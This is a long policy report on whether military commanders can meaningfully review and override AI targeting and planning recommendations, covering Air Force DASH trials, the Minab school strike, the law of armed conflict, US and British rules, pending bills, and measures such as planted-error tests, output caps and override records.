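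Ohlund wants software to present commanders with a "menu of decisions". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a future in which the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and the human will "just make some final decisions". He calls this person "on the loop". By the usual definition the person is still in the loop, but can only approve options the computer has produced.

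There is also decent evidence that planning software may broaden officers' thinking. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He saw the software's purpose as suggesting options he "wouldn't have otherwise thought of". *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an older Army experiment in which one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used software. The experimenters found no evidence that the software encouraged a "cookbook approach", and thought it might encourage more inventive plans because officers could explore more options quickly. However, two teams are a very small sample, and the point about inventiveness concerns the software's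 potential.

Software can therefore give a staff with narrow experience more options. But Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. This means he is least able to check the suggestions that add most to what he knows.

### The case for deferring to the software

Suppose the best tool's plans are valid 97% of the time in war and the staff's 48%. Over 100 decisions, a commander who always accepts the software's plan gets about three bad plans, while one who replaces 20 of them with staff plans, on hunches no better than chance, gets about 13. Some of the ten extra bad plans would kill aircrew, and each replacement would delay the force by 19 minutes while the staff wrote it. People do reject machines on such hunches. The War Zone mentions a pilot in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who switched off an AI assistant because he was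 convinced it would endanger him.

The override condition at the start of this report takes a specific form here, because the staff has to put another plan in place of the one it rejects. Let m be the share of the software's plans that are valid and s the share of the staff's replacements. If bad plans are equally costly whoever writes them, replacing a plan helps only when the reason for doubt is more common among bad plans than among good ones by a factor of at least

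[m / (1 − m)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

| Software's plans valid | Staff's replacements valid | How many times more common the warning sign must be in bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 48% | 35 |
| 97% | 86% | 5.3 |
| 70% | 48% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 86% | 0.4, so the staff's plan is better even without a warning sign |

The 86% is the chance that at least one of three independent plans is valid if each has a 48% chance. It applies to a staff that has time to write three plans and can tell which one works.

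A general feeling of unease is very unlikely to be 35 times as common with bad plans as with good ones. Cloud over the target of an infrared-guided weapon might be that much more common with bad plans, since few plans with that combination would succeed. So even on the DASH 3 figures, a commander should act on a specific physical fault. Repairing the plan, for instance by changing the weapon, is often better than replacing it, and Claude said that some of the DASH 2 plans needed only a little more work.

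This is a strong argument for deferring to AI in decisions that resemble the trial. Deference could also reinforce itself. Staff who stopped writing plans would lose skill, as Hawley feared Patriot crews would, and their own plans would become an even worse alternative to the AI's.

### An enemy who adapts

The briefing papers in DASH 3 listed the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. A real enemy tries to make these probabilities wrong by moving launchers, building decoys and studying earlier attacks.

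Software that always picks the plan with the best score can also become predictable. Suppose a northern route succeeds 90% of the time and a southern one 80%, but either falls to 30% if the enemy's only mobile missile battery guards it. In a scripted trial where the battery stays away from both routes, the northern plan always scores higher. Once the enemy notices the pattern and moves the battery north, that plan succeeds only 30% of the time. A planner who chose north at random about 45% of the time would succeed about 57% of the time wherever the battery went. Judges who scored each plan separately would still rate the predictable planner higher.

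If an adaptive enemy cut the software's validity from 97% to 70%, the warning sign in the table would need to be only 2.5 times as common in bad plans as in good ones, and an experienced officer's doubts might well meet that standard. But people can be predictable too, and their 48% validity came from the same trial. The objection casts doubt on the 97% figure but doesn't show that a human staff would beat the software in a real war.

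In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that the rules of engagement changed during an Air Force trial in July 2026, while operators were working. Ohlund said the experimentation focused on game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The release gives no validity figures, and a single percentage would mean less when judges could reasonably disagree about the best plan.

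### What a trial would have to measure

The DASH 3 results do not include the quality of the plans after people had reviewed them. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) set out to measure the加combined human-machine team's speed and accuracy, how many decisions it missed and how confident the operators were. Henley's release instead gives validity for the software's plans and for people's, so readers cannot tell whether human review raised or lowered the best tool's 97%.

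To measure how many bad plans a commander catches, which a team's overall accuracy does not show, the organisers would have to plant faults in some plans. They would then count how often commanders found the faults and how often they rejected sound plans. Without planted faults, a trial with a natural fault rate of 3% would need about 2,000 plans to include 60 bad ones. Planting faults requires far fewer plans, but commanders who meet them often will check harder than they would in war, so at least some groups should see them only rarely. Even with 60 faulty plans, a measured catch rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 63%.

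The faults should cover fuel, weapons, enemy behaviour and the commander's intent, because someone who spots a fuel error may miss other kinds. To measure narrowing, the organisers could remove the best plan from some menus and see whether anyone asked for it or thought of it. The laboratory already planned to ask operators how confident they were, so it could check whether they were less confident in the faulty plans.

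Independent judges could score the plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them. A live opposing team allowed to learn from earlier attacks could then play against both the accepted and the rejected plans. Without testing the rejected plans, researchers could not count the good ones that commanders turned down.

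## What laws and military rules require of human judgement

In the Air Force trials, the organisers set their own criteria for a valid plan. In war, the law of armed conflict sets a minimum standard for the checks before an attack, and national rules add requirements for software, training and approval. Nearly all of these rules put a person in charge, but very few guarantee that person the time or evidence needed to reject an AI recommendation.

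### The duty to verify a target

The main duties come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. In practice, the first duty requires people to challenge an AI recommendation before they have a specific reason to doubt it, and the second requires them to override it. Because the article covers planners, it arguably also applies to officers who set a threshold in advance, as those using Lavender did.

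More than 170 states, including Britain, have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike published by Just Security, treats the verification duty as customary international law, which also binds states that have not joined.

Article 52 sets a related rule for buildings that normally serve civilians, such as schools. If there is doubt about whether such a building is civilian, an attacker must presume that it is. A definite label can prevent that doubt from arising, because an officer who reads "naval facility" on a screen does not know that the building is a school.

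The United States adds a good-faith test and considers an attack lawful if the attacker honestly and reasonably believed that the target was military. Whether it was reasonable to trust the software then becomes a legal question. An officer who knew that Maven did not check the age of its records could hardly justify relying on it to do so. An officer whose superiors never explained this might have a better defence, although the force as a whole could still have failed in its duty.

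States must investigate credible allegations against their own forces, but somebody usually has to make one first. A strike on a school produces an allegation, but if staff skip the same checks and the missile happens to hit a real barracks, probably nobody outside the headquarters will know.

### Does a faster tempo reduce the duty?

When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Just Security similarly writes that the standard depends on the time and resources available. Lawyers disagree about how the standard applies when time is short because the commander chose to act quickly.

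Suppose a staff can properly check 100 targets in a day and its software proposes 1,000. On one reading, the staff must check all 1,000 as well as it can in that day, and the force may then attack them. On the other, the force may attack the 100 and must leave the rest until someone has checked them. These numbers are realistic, since the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran were ten times what US forces could process before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

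A serious argument supports the first reading. Speed is a military consideration, and a force that strikes quickly gives the enemy less time to move or fire launchers. A shorter war might also kill fewer civilians.

Amoroso and colleagues, by contrast, argue that existing law already requires real human control over decision-support systems and obliges forces to resist the desire for speed. *When Intelligence Fails* supports them on one point, since the duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies throughout planning, not just at approval. A commander's choice of tempo is part of that planning.

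The second reading seems better for fixed buildings. Article 57 applies to each attack, so a commander should be able to explain why this particular building could not wait. The commander could point to a launcher about to fire, but not to the 999 other targets to get through. The need for surprise on the first day of a war is a harder case, but it justifies rushing only the checks that the staff could not have done beforehand.

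Faster software may even increase what the law requires. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven's growing use had cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). If he is right, staff could spend some of the saved time on checks that were impractical before.

Marta Bo makes a similar argument about settings in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She writes that these platforms can flag old data, and that failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Later reporting supports only part of her premise. The Pentagon's target-development platform did issue alerts about old intelligence, but after the strike Palantir added features to recheck it. Her argument is stronger for future strikes, because a force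 that leaves such features off would struggle to argue that checking was impracticable.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers

The best-known US rule on AI in war is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording was still part of Pentagon policy in July 2026.

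The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. This flexibility is useful because a review long enough to check a list of buildings could get a Patriot air-defence crew killed. But it also makes a breach hard to identify, because the directive sets no minimum review time that would show a 20-second review to be too short.

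The requirement also concerns design, so a system that lets an officer reject a target can comply even if no officer ever rejects one. The directive does require displays that trained operators can readily understand, and training on a system's limits, which would help an officer know when to object. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. Those reviews could reveal a badly designed weapon, but they would not show whether anyone exercised judgement in a particular strike.

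The directive applies only to weapon systems, so most software that just makes recommendations falls outside it. The boundary is awkward because the same advice can be treated differently depending on which system gives it. A semi-autonomous weapon can include functions that point out possible targets to its operator, so a targeting aid built into a missile battery is covered. A separate planning program that gives the same advice probably isn't, even if an officer can use it to choose a strike package with one click.

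Congress has tightened its oversight but has not changed this boundary. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of waivers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the Pentagon can still rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress (ARI, 2026).

The House Armed Services Committee proposed a larger change in 2026. Its defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the policy to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, this includes operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, called it a "big change". He said a conventional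 staff has many planners with different expertise who check one another's work, but nobody can easily see how an AI system reached its plan.

### Mandatory current data and optional vetting

US targeting doctrine is more specific about evidence than the directive is. According to Just Security's interpretation, Joint Publication 3-60, the main US manual on targeting, requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources. Under this interpretation, an officer may not simply accept a label inherited from a database, whether or not AI selected the target.

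Staff must use current data, but target vetting by the wider intelligence agencies is reportedly optional, so the same staff can decide whether anyone outside the command checks that they did.

Joint doctrine applies to US forces, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. A serious failure to follow it could lead to a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law. Just Security considers this charge more realistic than a war crimes prosecution for Minab, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But they would have to tie the failure to a specific person who knew, or should have known, of a duty to check. That is difficult if an analyst trusted the database, a lawyer trusted the analyst and a commander trusted both.

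### British rules and international texts

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, came out in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to programs that only rank targets as well as to weapons. Several international texts also mention human judgement or automation bias, but they are much weaker.

| Text | Who is bound | What it asks for | How a breach would come to light |
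|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | The UK Ministry of Defence and its personnel, as internal policy | Ethical risk assessments and senior officers responsible for AI | Internal assurance, or an inquiry after an accident |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | More than 50 states that endorsed it, politically but not legally | Training so that users understand a system's limits and the risk of automation bias falls | Governments' own reports, since it created no inspectors |
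| Draft text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons | Nobody while it remains a draft | Measures to reduce automation bias among operators | No inspection body |
| US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | The two governments, politically | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No inspection body |

The Political Declaration is the international text most relevant to commanders who receive AI recommendations, because it expressly includes decision-support systems. Its weakness is that it leaves "training" undefined, so the term could mean anything from an hour of slides to a month of practice with planted errors. The United States and Britain have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

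The UN group, which works under a treaty on conventional weapons, deals with weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so its language on automation bias would not apply to a staff that approves a target list. The group also works by consensus, so any major military power can block a stricter rule.

In November 2024 the White House announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is clear, but it does not cover conventional targeting, so it does not affect how military staff review a list of buildings proposed as targets.

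### Bills that would require a review

The most concrete requirement for human review is in a bipartisan House bill introduced on 17 July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that, for five years, the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt, which is sensible when a crew has a minute to decide.

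The test might not have saved the school in Minab. The old database entry was a non-AI source, and it matched Maven's recommendation because the recommendation relied on it. Lavender's reviewers also used a non-AI source when they listened to a man's voice. A better test would require the second source to be independent of the first and recent enough to show the building's current use. The bill's general requirement is even looser. It would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so approval alone would be enough.

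The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would instead make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. Systems would have to show operators the quality and sufficiency of the data they use, and keep records detailed enough for a later review. A warning about data quality would be directly relevant to an error like the one in Minab.

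Two definitions weaken the bill. It covers AI that recommends targets, but only in an autonomous or semi-autonomous "weapon system", so the Pentagon could argue that the bill doesn't cover a planning program such as Maven. It also defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. That officer can slow an operation down, but is unlikely to see the evidence for any one building.

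The Senate's defence bill draws on several such proposals. According to Just Security's review of the bill, operators would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force. The Pentagon would train personnel to question and override AI outputs, and would record failures in an incident repository. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Oversight and wider use can coexist, but wider use gives the same people more recommendations to review.

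Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is meant to focus human attention where it would help most by sending uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review. This could catch a doubtful image classification, but it might miss an outdated record that isn't flagged as unusual. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators, a standard that at least accounts for human error. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wants oversight but worries about missed opportunities if Congress is slow to loosen restrictions as AI improves.

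None of the Senate proposals specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs, and Just Security found that none addresses the pace of operations. ARI quotes a letter asking Congress for an operator with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That wording is closer to what an override requires, but a court or inspector would still have to decide how much time and information is enough. The House and Senate normally agree on a compromise defence bill in December or January.

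### The September 2026 hearing

According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They were probably testifying at a hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The hearing's record includes a newspaper article from late August, which fits that date.

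The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists no Pentagon official, so the hearing offered little chance to test the critics' claims against the military's account of its reviews. The commission cannot write legislation, though it can publicise a problem.

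### Is existing law enough?

Many military lawyers think existing law is sufficient. The duty to verify a target is the same whether its label comes from a card index or from Maven, and people remain responsible in both cases. The Minab strike gives this view some support. Just Security identified a breach of the duty to take precautions, and the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Neither relied on a special rule for AI. A rule that demanded extra checks only for AI-generated targets could also imply that human-made lists are safer, even though people left the Minab school on a target list for years.

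Critics reply that a person can approve every strike without assessing any of them. Amoroso and colleagues call the result a "procedural façade of control". *The Autonomous Conductor*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, adds that software can steer a decision by limiting the options on the screen, even when a commander is nominally in charge. An officer who clicks "approve" on 300 targets has satisfied a rule that requires human approval, and the log, which will show a name and a time, may not show whether the officer opened any of the files.

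This criticism is very persuasive against rules that require only approval. It is less persuasive against Article 57, because signing a form does not verify a target, and an officer who could have checked a building and did not has failed in the duty. The lawyers are therefore largely right about what the law demands, but their answer on enforcement is weaker. Evidence of what a reviewer checked is usually classified, and the force that holds it also decides whether to investigate. The records that Schiff's bill would require could help with enforcement if they captured which evidence each reviewer opened, when that evidence was collected and how long the review took.

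## Organisational measures that could make override possible

The law requires commanders to verify targets, but armed forces decide how many reviewers to employ, what their screens show and what happens to an officer who rejects an AI recommendation. To override one, a commander needs time, independent evidence, knowledge of the system and authority they can use in practice. Most organisational measures provide only one or two of these.

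CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) recommends that commanders set criteria for using a system, train and examine its operators, recertify units continually, appoint a "responsible AI officer" in each unit and document incidents. Amoroso and colleagues propose "extended meaningful human control", which combines software designed around human limits, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure. They want these measures written into a treaty or, failing that, into national doctrine. Both proposals are based on known failures and human psychology rather than on trials of the measures.

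| Measure | Who acts, and when | What it supplies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The commander, before an operation | Time, knowledge of the system | Slower manual work outside the limits |
| Cap on output | The head of targeting, each day | Time | Lower-priority targets wait |
| Separate checking cell | Analysts outside the targeting team, before approval | Independent evidence | More staff |
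| Source dates on screen | The programme office, before fielding | Knowledge of the evidence | Database work and more holds |
| Planted errors | Exercise staff, before deployment and regularly afterwards | Knowledge of how well reviewers check | Reviewers' time |
| Power to halt | Any member of staff, until the attack | Authority | False alarms |
| Override records | Reviewers at once, analysts later | Knowledge of the system | A few minutes per decision |

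### Limits on use and on output

The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can fire by itself, but crews may enable that mode only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. CSET wants similar rules for decision-support systems. A commander would authorise a system for a particular time, place and purpose, and withdraw the authorisation when conditions change in ways that could affect the system's performance. For example, a commander might allow it to propose radar sites as targets in open desert, where testers have measured its errors, but not buildings in a city where its errors haven't been measured.

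If the Israeli army had approved Lavender only at the threshold that staff had tested, each later reduction would have required testing a new sample.

Limits can also apply to users. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. It would be irresponsible to give the same tool to a senior commander who lacks the background to notice a missed indicator or an invented fact. But limits that are too broad can disable a system, as the Air Force did to Patriot in 2003 by requiring permission for each shot.

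A cap on the software's output limits recommendations to the number that staff can check. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day and spend 30 minutes on each target can check 200 a day, so software that produces 1,000 a day would release 200 and hold the rest. The cap needs a fixed minimum time for each check, because staff under pressure could otherwise raise the cap to 1,000 by cutting each check to six minutes.

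The evidence for a cap is indirect and comes mainly from the face-matching experiment, in which people with less time relied more on the software. A cap also would not fix a check that tests the wrong thing, such as listening for a man's voice.

A force could assign some of the staff freed by AI to review its recommendations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. If the corps added 100 people who only checked targets, the team would still be 94% smaller than in 2003. The comparison is rough, since the two teams may not have done identical work, but it suggests that better review would take only a small part of the labour saved.

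### A separate cell with its own sources

Analysts outside the targeting team could look up each site in sources that the targeting software does not use, such as public maps, local websites and recent images. The experiments on answering first suggest that these analysts should describe the building before they see its label. Analysts doing this at Minab would probably have found the school's website within minutes.

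US Central Command has adopted part of this. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, says the command added more open-source intelligence to its targeting process. It also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The article doesn't give the number of errors these changes have caught, and some defence officials still worry that old intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

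Advisers with separate roles can still rely on the same evidence. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. The policy adviser can object to a lawful strike that would split a coalition or turn a local community against the force. This is a safeguard against unwise strikes, but it does not protect against a wrong label in a folder that both advisers read.

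The cell also needs a way to correct database records. The Yeshiva World notes that Maven cannot itself correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. If analysts find a school and only delete it from today's list, it may reappear on next month's because the record is unchanged. Someone has to be responsible for correcting the database entry by a deadline, or the discovery may come to nothing, as the 2019 note about Minab did.

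### Source dates that lead to a hold

Showing the age of a record probably adds the least work for the reviewer, who only has to read a date. That date has to be when the record was last compared with a new image. Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times, so a "last reviewed" date could have looked reassuringly recent.

Commanders can also easily ignore the date shown on an intelligence record. Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the first strikes on Iran. A stronger safeguard would block an old record until a named officer had checked it or accepted the risk in writing. Amoroso and colleagues similarly want software to slow people down at high-stakes decisions and to flag situations in which users are likely to rely on it too much.

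If 300 records on a list of 1,000 are too old, checking each for five minutes takes 25 hours of work, which ten people can finish in about two and a half hours before a campaign. But if the age limit flags 900 of the 1,000, reviewers will probably start clearing them without a proper check. The limit therefore has to reflect how quickly a type of site changes, since a runway can keep its function for decades while a house may change occupants in a week.

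### Why an override rate misleads

It is tempting to judge reviewers by how often they reject advice. The three units below are invented, and each receives 1,000 recommendations.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Correct ones rejected | 4 | 9 | 196 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 21% |
| Wrong ones approved | 4 | 89 | 4 |
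| Expected catches if 50 errors are planted | 40 | 5 or 6 | 40 |

Units A and B have the same override rate, but A has good software and alert reviewers, while B has poor software and passive reviewers and approves 22 times as many errors. Unit C overrides ten times as often as A but catches no more errors, because nearly all its extra rejections are mistakes. High override rates are also a familiar problem in medicine, where doctors dismiss a large share of the drug-safety warnings in prescribing software, often rightly, because many of the warnings are trivial. A high override rate may therefore reflect the quality of the warnings more than the doctors' judgment.

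Planting errors among the AI's recommendations helps distinguish commanders who catch errors from those who miss them, because the test's organisers know the right answers. Airport security uses this method routinely. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener reports them and then reveals that they were fake. To identify commanders who also reject good recommendations, the organisers need to include targets they know to be sound and count the wrongful rejections.

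Suppose the organisers of an exercise plant 50 errors in a target list and the reviewers catch 15. The detection rate is 30%, but with only 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 44%. The commander can be fairly confident that these reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but cannot tell whether they catch a fifth or two-fifths.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers miss. If the same reviewers caught 12 real errors last month, and those were 30% of the total, there were about 40 and they missed about 28. Using the two ends of the interval, the number missed ranges from about 15 to 51. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Organisers can make this more likely by modelling the planted errors on past mistakes.

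An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness in catching one type of error. Of the 50 planted errors, 15 might be wrong coordinates and 35 outdated records. If reviewers caught ten of the wrong coordinates and five of the outdated records, their detection rates would be 67% and 14%. More training in reading coordinates would then do little to prevent another error like the one at Minab.

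Small exercises also measure improvement imprecisely. If the unit trains for a month and then catches 25 of 50, the measured gain is 20 percentage points, but the true gain could plausibly be from about one point to 39. Running several exercises, or pooling results from several units, would give a more precise estimate.

An exercise in which reviewers check 500 targets, 50 of them planted errors, takes about 83 hours at ten minutes per target, or roughly a day for each of ten reviewers. It should run on a separate copy of the system so that a false target can never reach a weapon. Frequent planted errors make reviewers more alert, which is a drawback in a trial but an advantage in training.

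*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes Australian simulations of decisions about lethal force. The researchers showed 81 trainee officers short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some films had correct AI-style labels on objects, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes.

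Reviewers like these could pass a test with only wrong labels and still gain nothing from correct ones. Including unlabelled cases in the test shows whether the software helps at all. The trainees' independence may not carry over to a targeting officer who reads a folder about a distant building, because the officer has no comparable view of the target.

Armed forces have the means to run such tests. Kahn notes that militaries can control their users through doctrine, organisational policy and rigorous training more closely than most other employers can. CSET proposes classroom study, practical experience and tailored examinations for people who work on lethal decisions, and names the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early leader in certifying users. Planted errors would suit such an examination, because a candidate can know a system's limits and still miss an outdated record.

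### Records of what happened next

Override records become useful when they include the outcome of each decision. For each decision, the unit could store the recommendation, the evidence the reviewer opened, the time taken and the reason for any change. A separate team would later investigate a random sample of both approved and rejected targets. This is often possible with buildings, since analysts can find out what a warehouse contained even if it was never struck.

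Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, considers assessing results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that civilian harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it just copies existing tasks. A force that does not assess the results cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse. He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

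Liang reports that the US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft also includes a repository that would cover near misses as well as failures. Near misses are more common than disasters and expose the same weaknesses. The stopped boarding of the Chinese ship is an obvious one to include. CSET wants operators and researchers to be able to search such a repository, with some reports open to the public. It would have each unit's responsible AI officer write the first account, as safety officers do after other accidents.

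Outside scrutiny would make the records more credible. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes after-action reports on where AI advice worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's main office for operational testing responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions, but a proposed budget cut of two-thirds could leave that office unable to do so adequately.

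Superiors should not use these records to rank individual reviewers. If a headquarters demanded a 5% override rate, officers could meet it by rejecting the least important targets on the list.

### The power to halt an attack

Junior staff are often closest to the evidence that contradicts an AI recommendation. On US aircraft carriers, even a low-ranking sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing, and control-room operators at nuclear power plants may shut down a reactor they believe is unsafe. A targeting staff could adopt a similar rule that lets any analyst briefly hold a strike and send the reason directly to the commander.

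A hold is a challenge rather than an override because the commander still decides, which limits the disruption it causes. Suppose five people see each of 200 targets a day and each wrongly halts 1% of them. Checking the roughly ten false alarms would take a little over three hours a day at 20 minutes each. The force may accept this delay when the targets are buildings. When the target is an incoming missile, a delay could get the crew killed, so the commander has to decide in advance which attacks a hold can stop and what happens when it expires.

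Practices on a carrier deck support the idea only by analogy, because a sailor can point to a person on the runway, while an analyst may have only a suspicion about a photograph. Speaking up is also not enough by itself. When an officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, nobody had the time or a working procedure to settle the matter.

### Software that checks other software

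A second program can check every recommendation without fatigue, though it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Palantir's new checks in Maven are a step towards this kind of review. Summers argues more generally that the technology that speeds up targeting should also improve oversight.

Suppose one program makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a second program that checks them catches 80% of the errors it does not share. If the programs share no errors, 10 remain. If 20 of the 50 come from a database that both programs use, the second program misses all 20 and catches 24 of the other 30, so 26 remain. Using a different company's model for the second program would not catch those 20, because the fault is in the shared data.

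Reviewers may also relax once a second program has approved a target. Suppose people alone would catch 40% of the 50 errors and let 30 through, but catch only 20% of whatever the second program leaves. If the two programs share no errors, about eight get through; if they share 20, about 21 do. At about 34 shared errors, the force is no better off than with people alone. Planted errors can measure this too, provided some are in the data that both programs use.

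### When delay costs lives

Commanders have a strong objection to these measures, which is that they can slow decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. A force that gives up this speed may let a missile launcher fire or leave its own troops under attack. Any resulting deaths also matter, although an inquiry may never connect them to a slow review.

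An invented example shows when the objection holds. A force has a 10% chance of being wrong about a target, and a wrong strike would kill 20 civilians. A ten-minute check would catch 80% of such errors, so it would save 1.6 lives on average. Suppose the suspected target is a launcher that, if real, has a 25% chance of firing during those ten minutes and killing ten people. There is a 90% chance that it is real, so waiting would lose 2.25 lives on average. That is more than the check would save, so the commander should strike without it. If the target is instead a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, the commander should check first, because the delay would do almost no harm.

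| Decision | Can review happen earlier? | Where the effort should go |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed building on a standing list | Yes, weeks or months before | Fresh images, a separate cell, source dates |
| A person the force is tracking | Partly | Identity beforehand, civilians nearby at the last moment |
| Mobile launcher | Partly | Tested limits and no-strike lists beforehand, one quick check of the area |
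| Missile approaching a ship or battery | Very little | Default mode, classification criteria and crew training |

For the last row, a commander's real chance to challenge the system comes before the battle, when the force chooses its settings. The British board's advice about Patriot's missile criteria was this kind of challenge, but it came after the Tornado's crew had been killed. A building that becomes an urgent target because someone important has just entered it is harder to deal with. Staff can check the building's normal use in advance, but they still have to find out who else is inside.

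Speed also helps less in some campaigns than commanders expect. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July 2026 Cooper had told Washington that the designated targets in Iran were mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. This weakens the case for rushing through the lower-priority buildings on a list, though it does not show that slower strikes would have served the United States better.

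### Who takes the blame

When an officer delays a strike, superiors notice at once and can easily identify who delayed it. Responsibility for a wrong strike is shared among the people who recorded, selected, reviewed and approved the target, and may take months to establish. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab, almost nine months after the attack.

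Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a target is wrong. If she holds the strike, there is a 70% chance that the target was sound and that she will be blamed for the delay. If she approves it and only one in five wrong strikes is ever traced to its reviewer, her chance of blame is 6%. Unless the penalty for a wrong strike is about 12 times as severe as the penalty for a needless delay, approval is safer for her career, even when holding the strike would do the force almost no harm.

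Other staff and the software itself can strengthen the incentive to accept an AI recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues describe an "authority bias", in which junior staff copy their superiors' relaxed attitude towards the machine's advice. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral buffering", in which people who share a decision with a machine can avoid some of the guilt if it goes wrong. Commanders may therefore encourage challenges more by publicly thanking an analyst who had good reason to pause a recommendation, even if the pause proved unnecessary, than by adding another hour of training.

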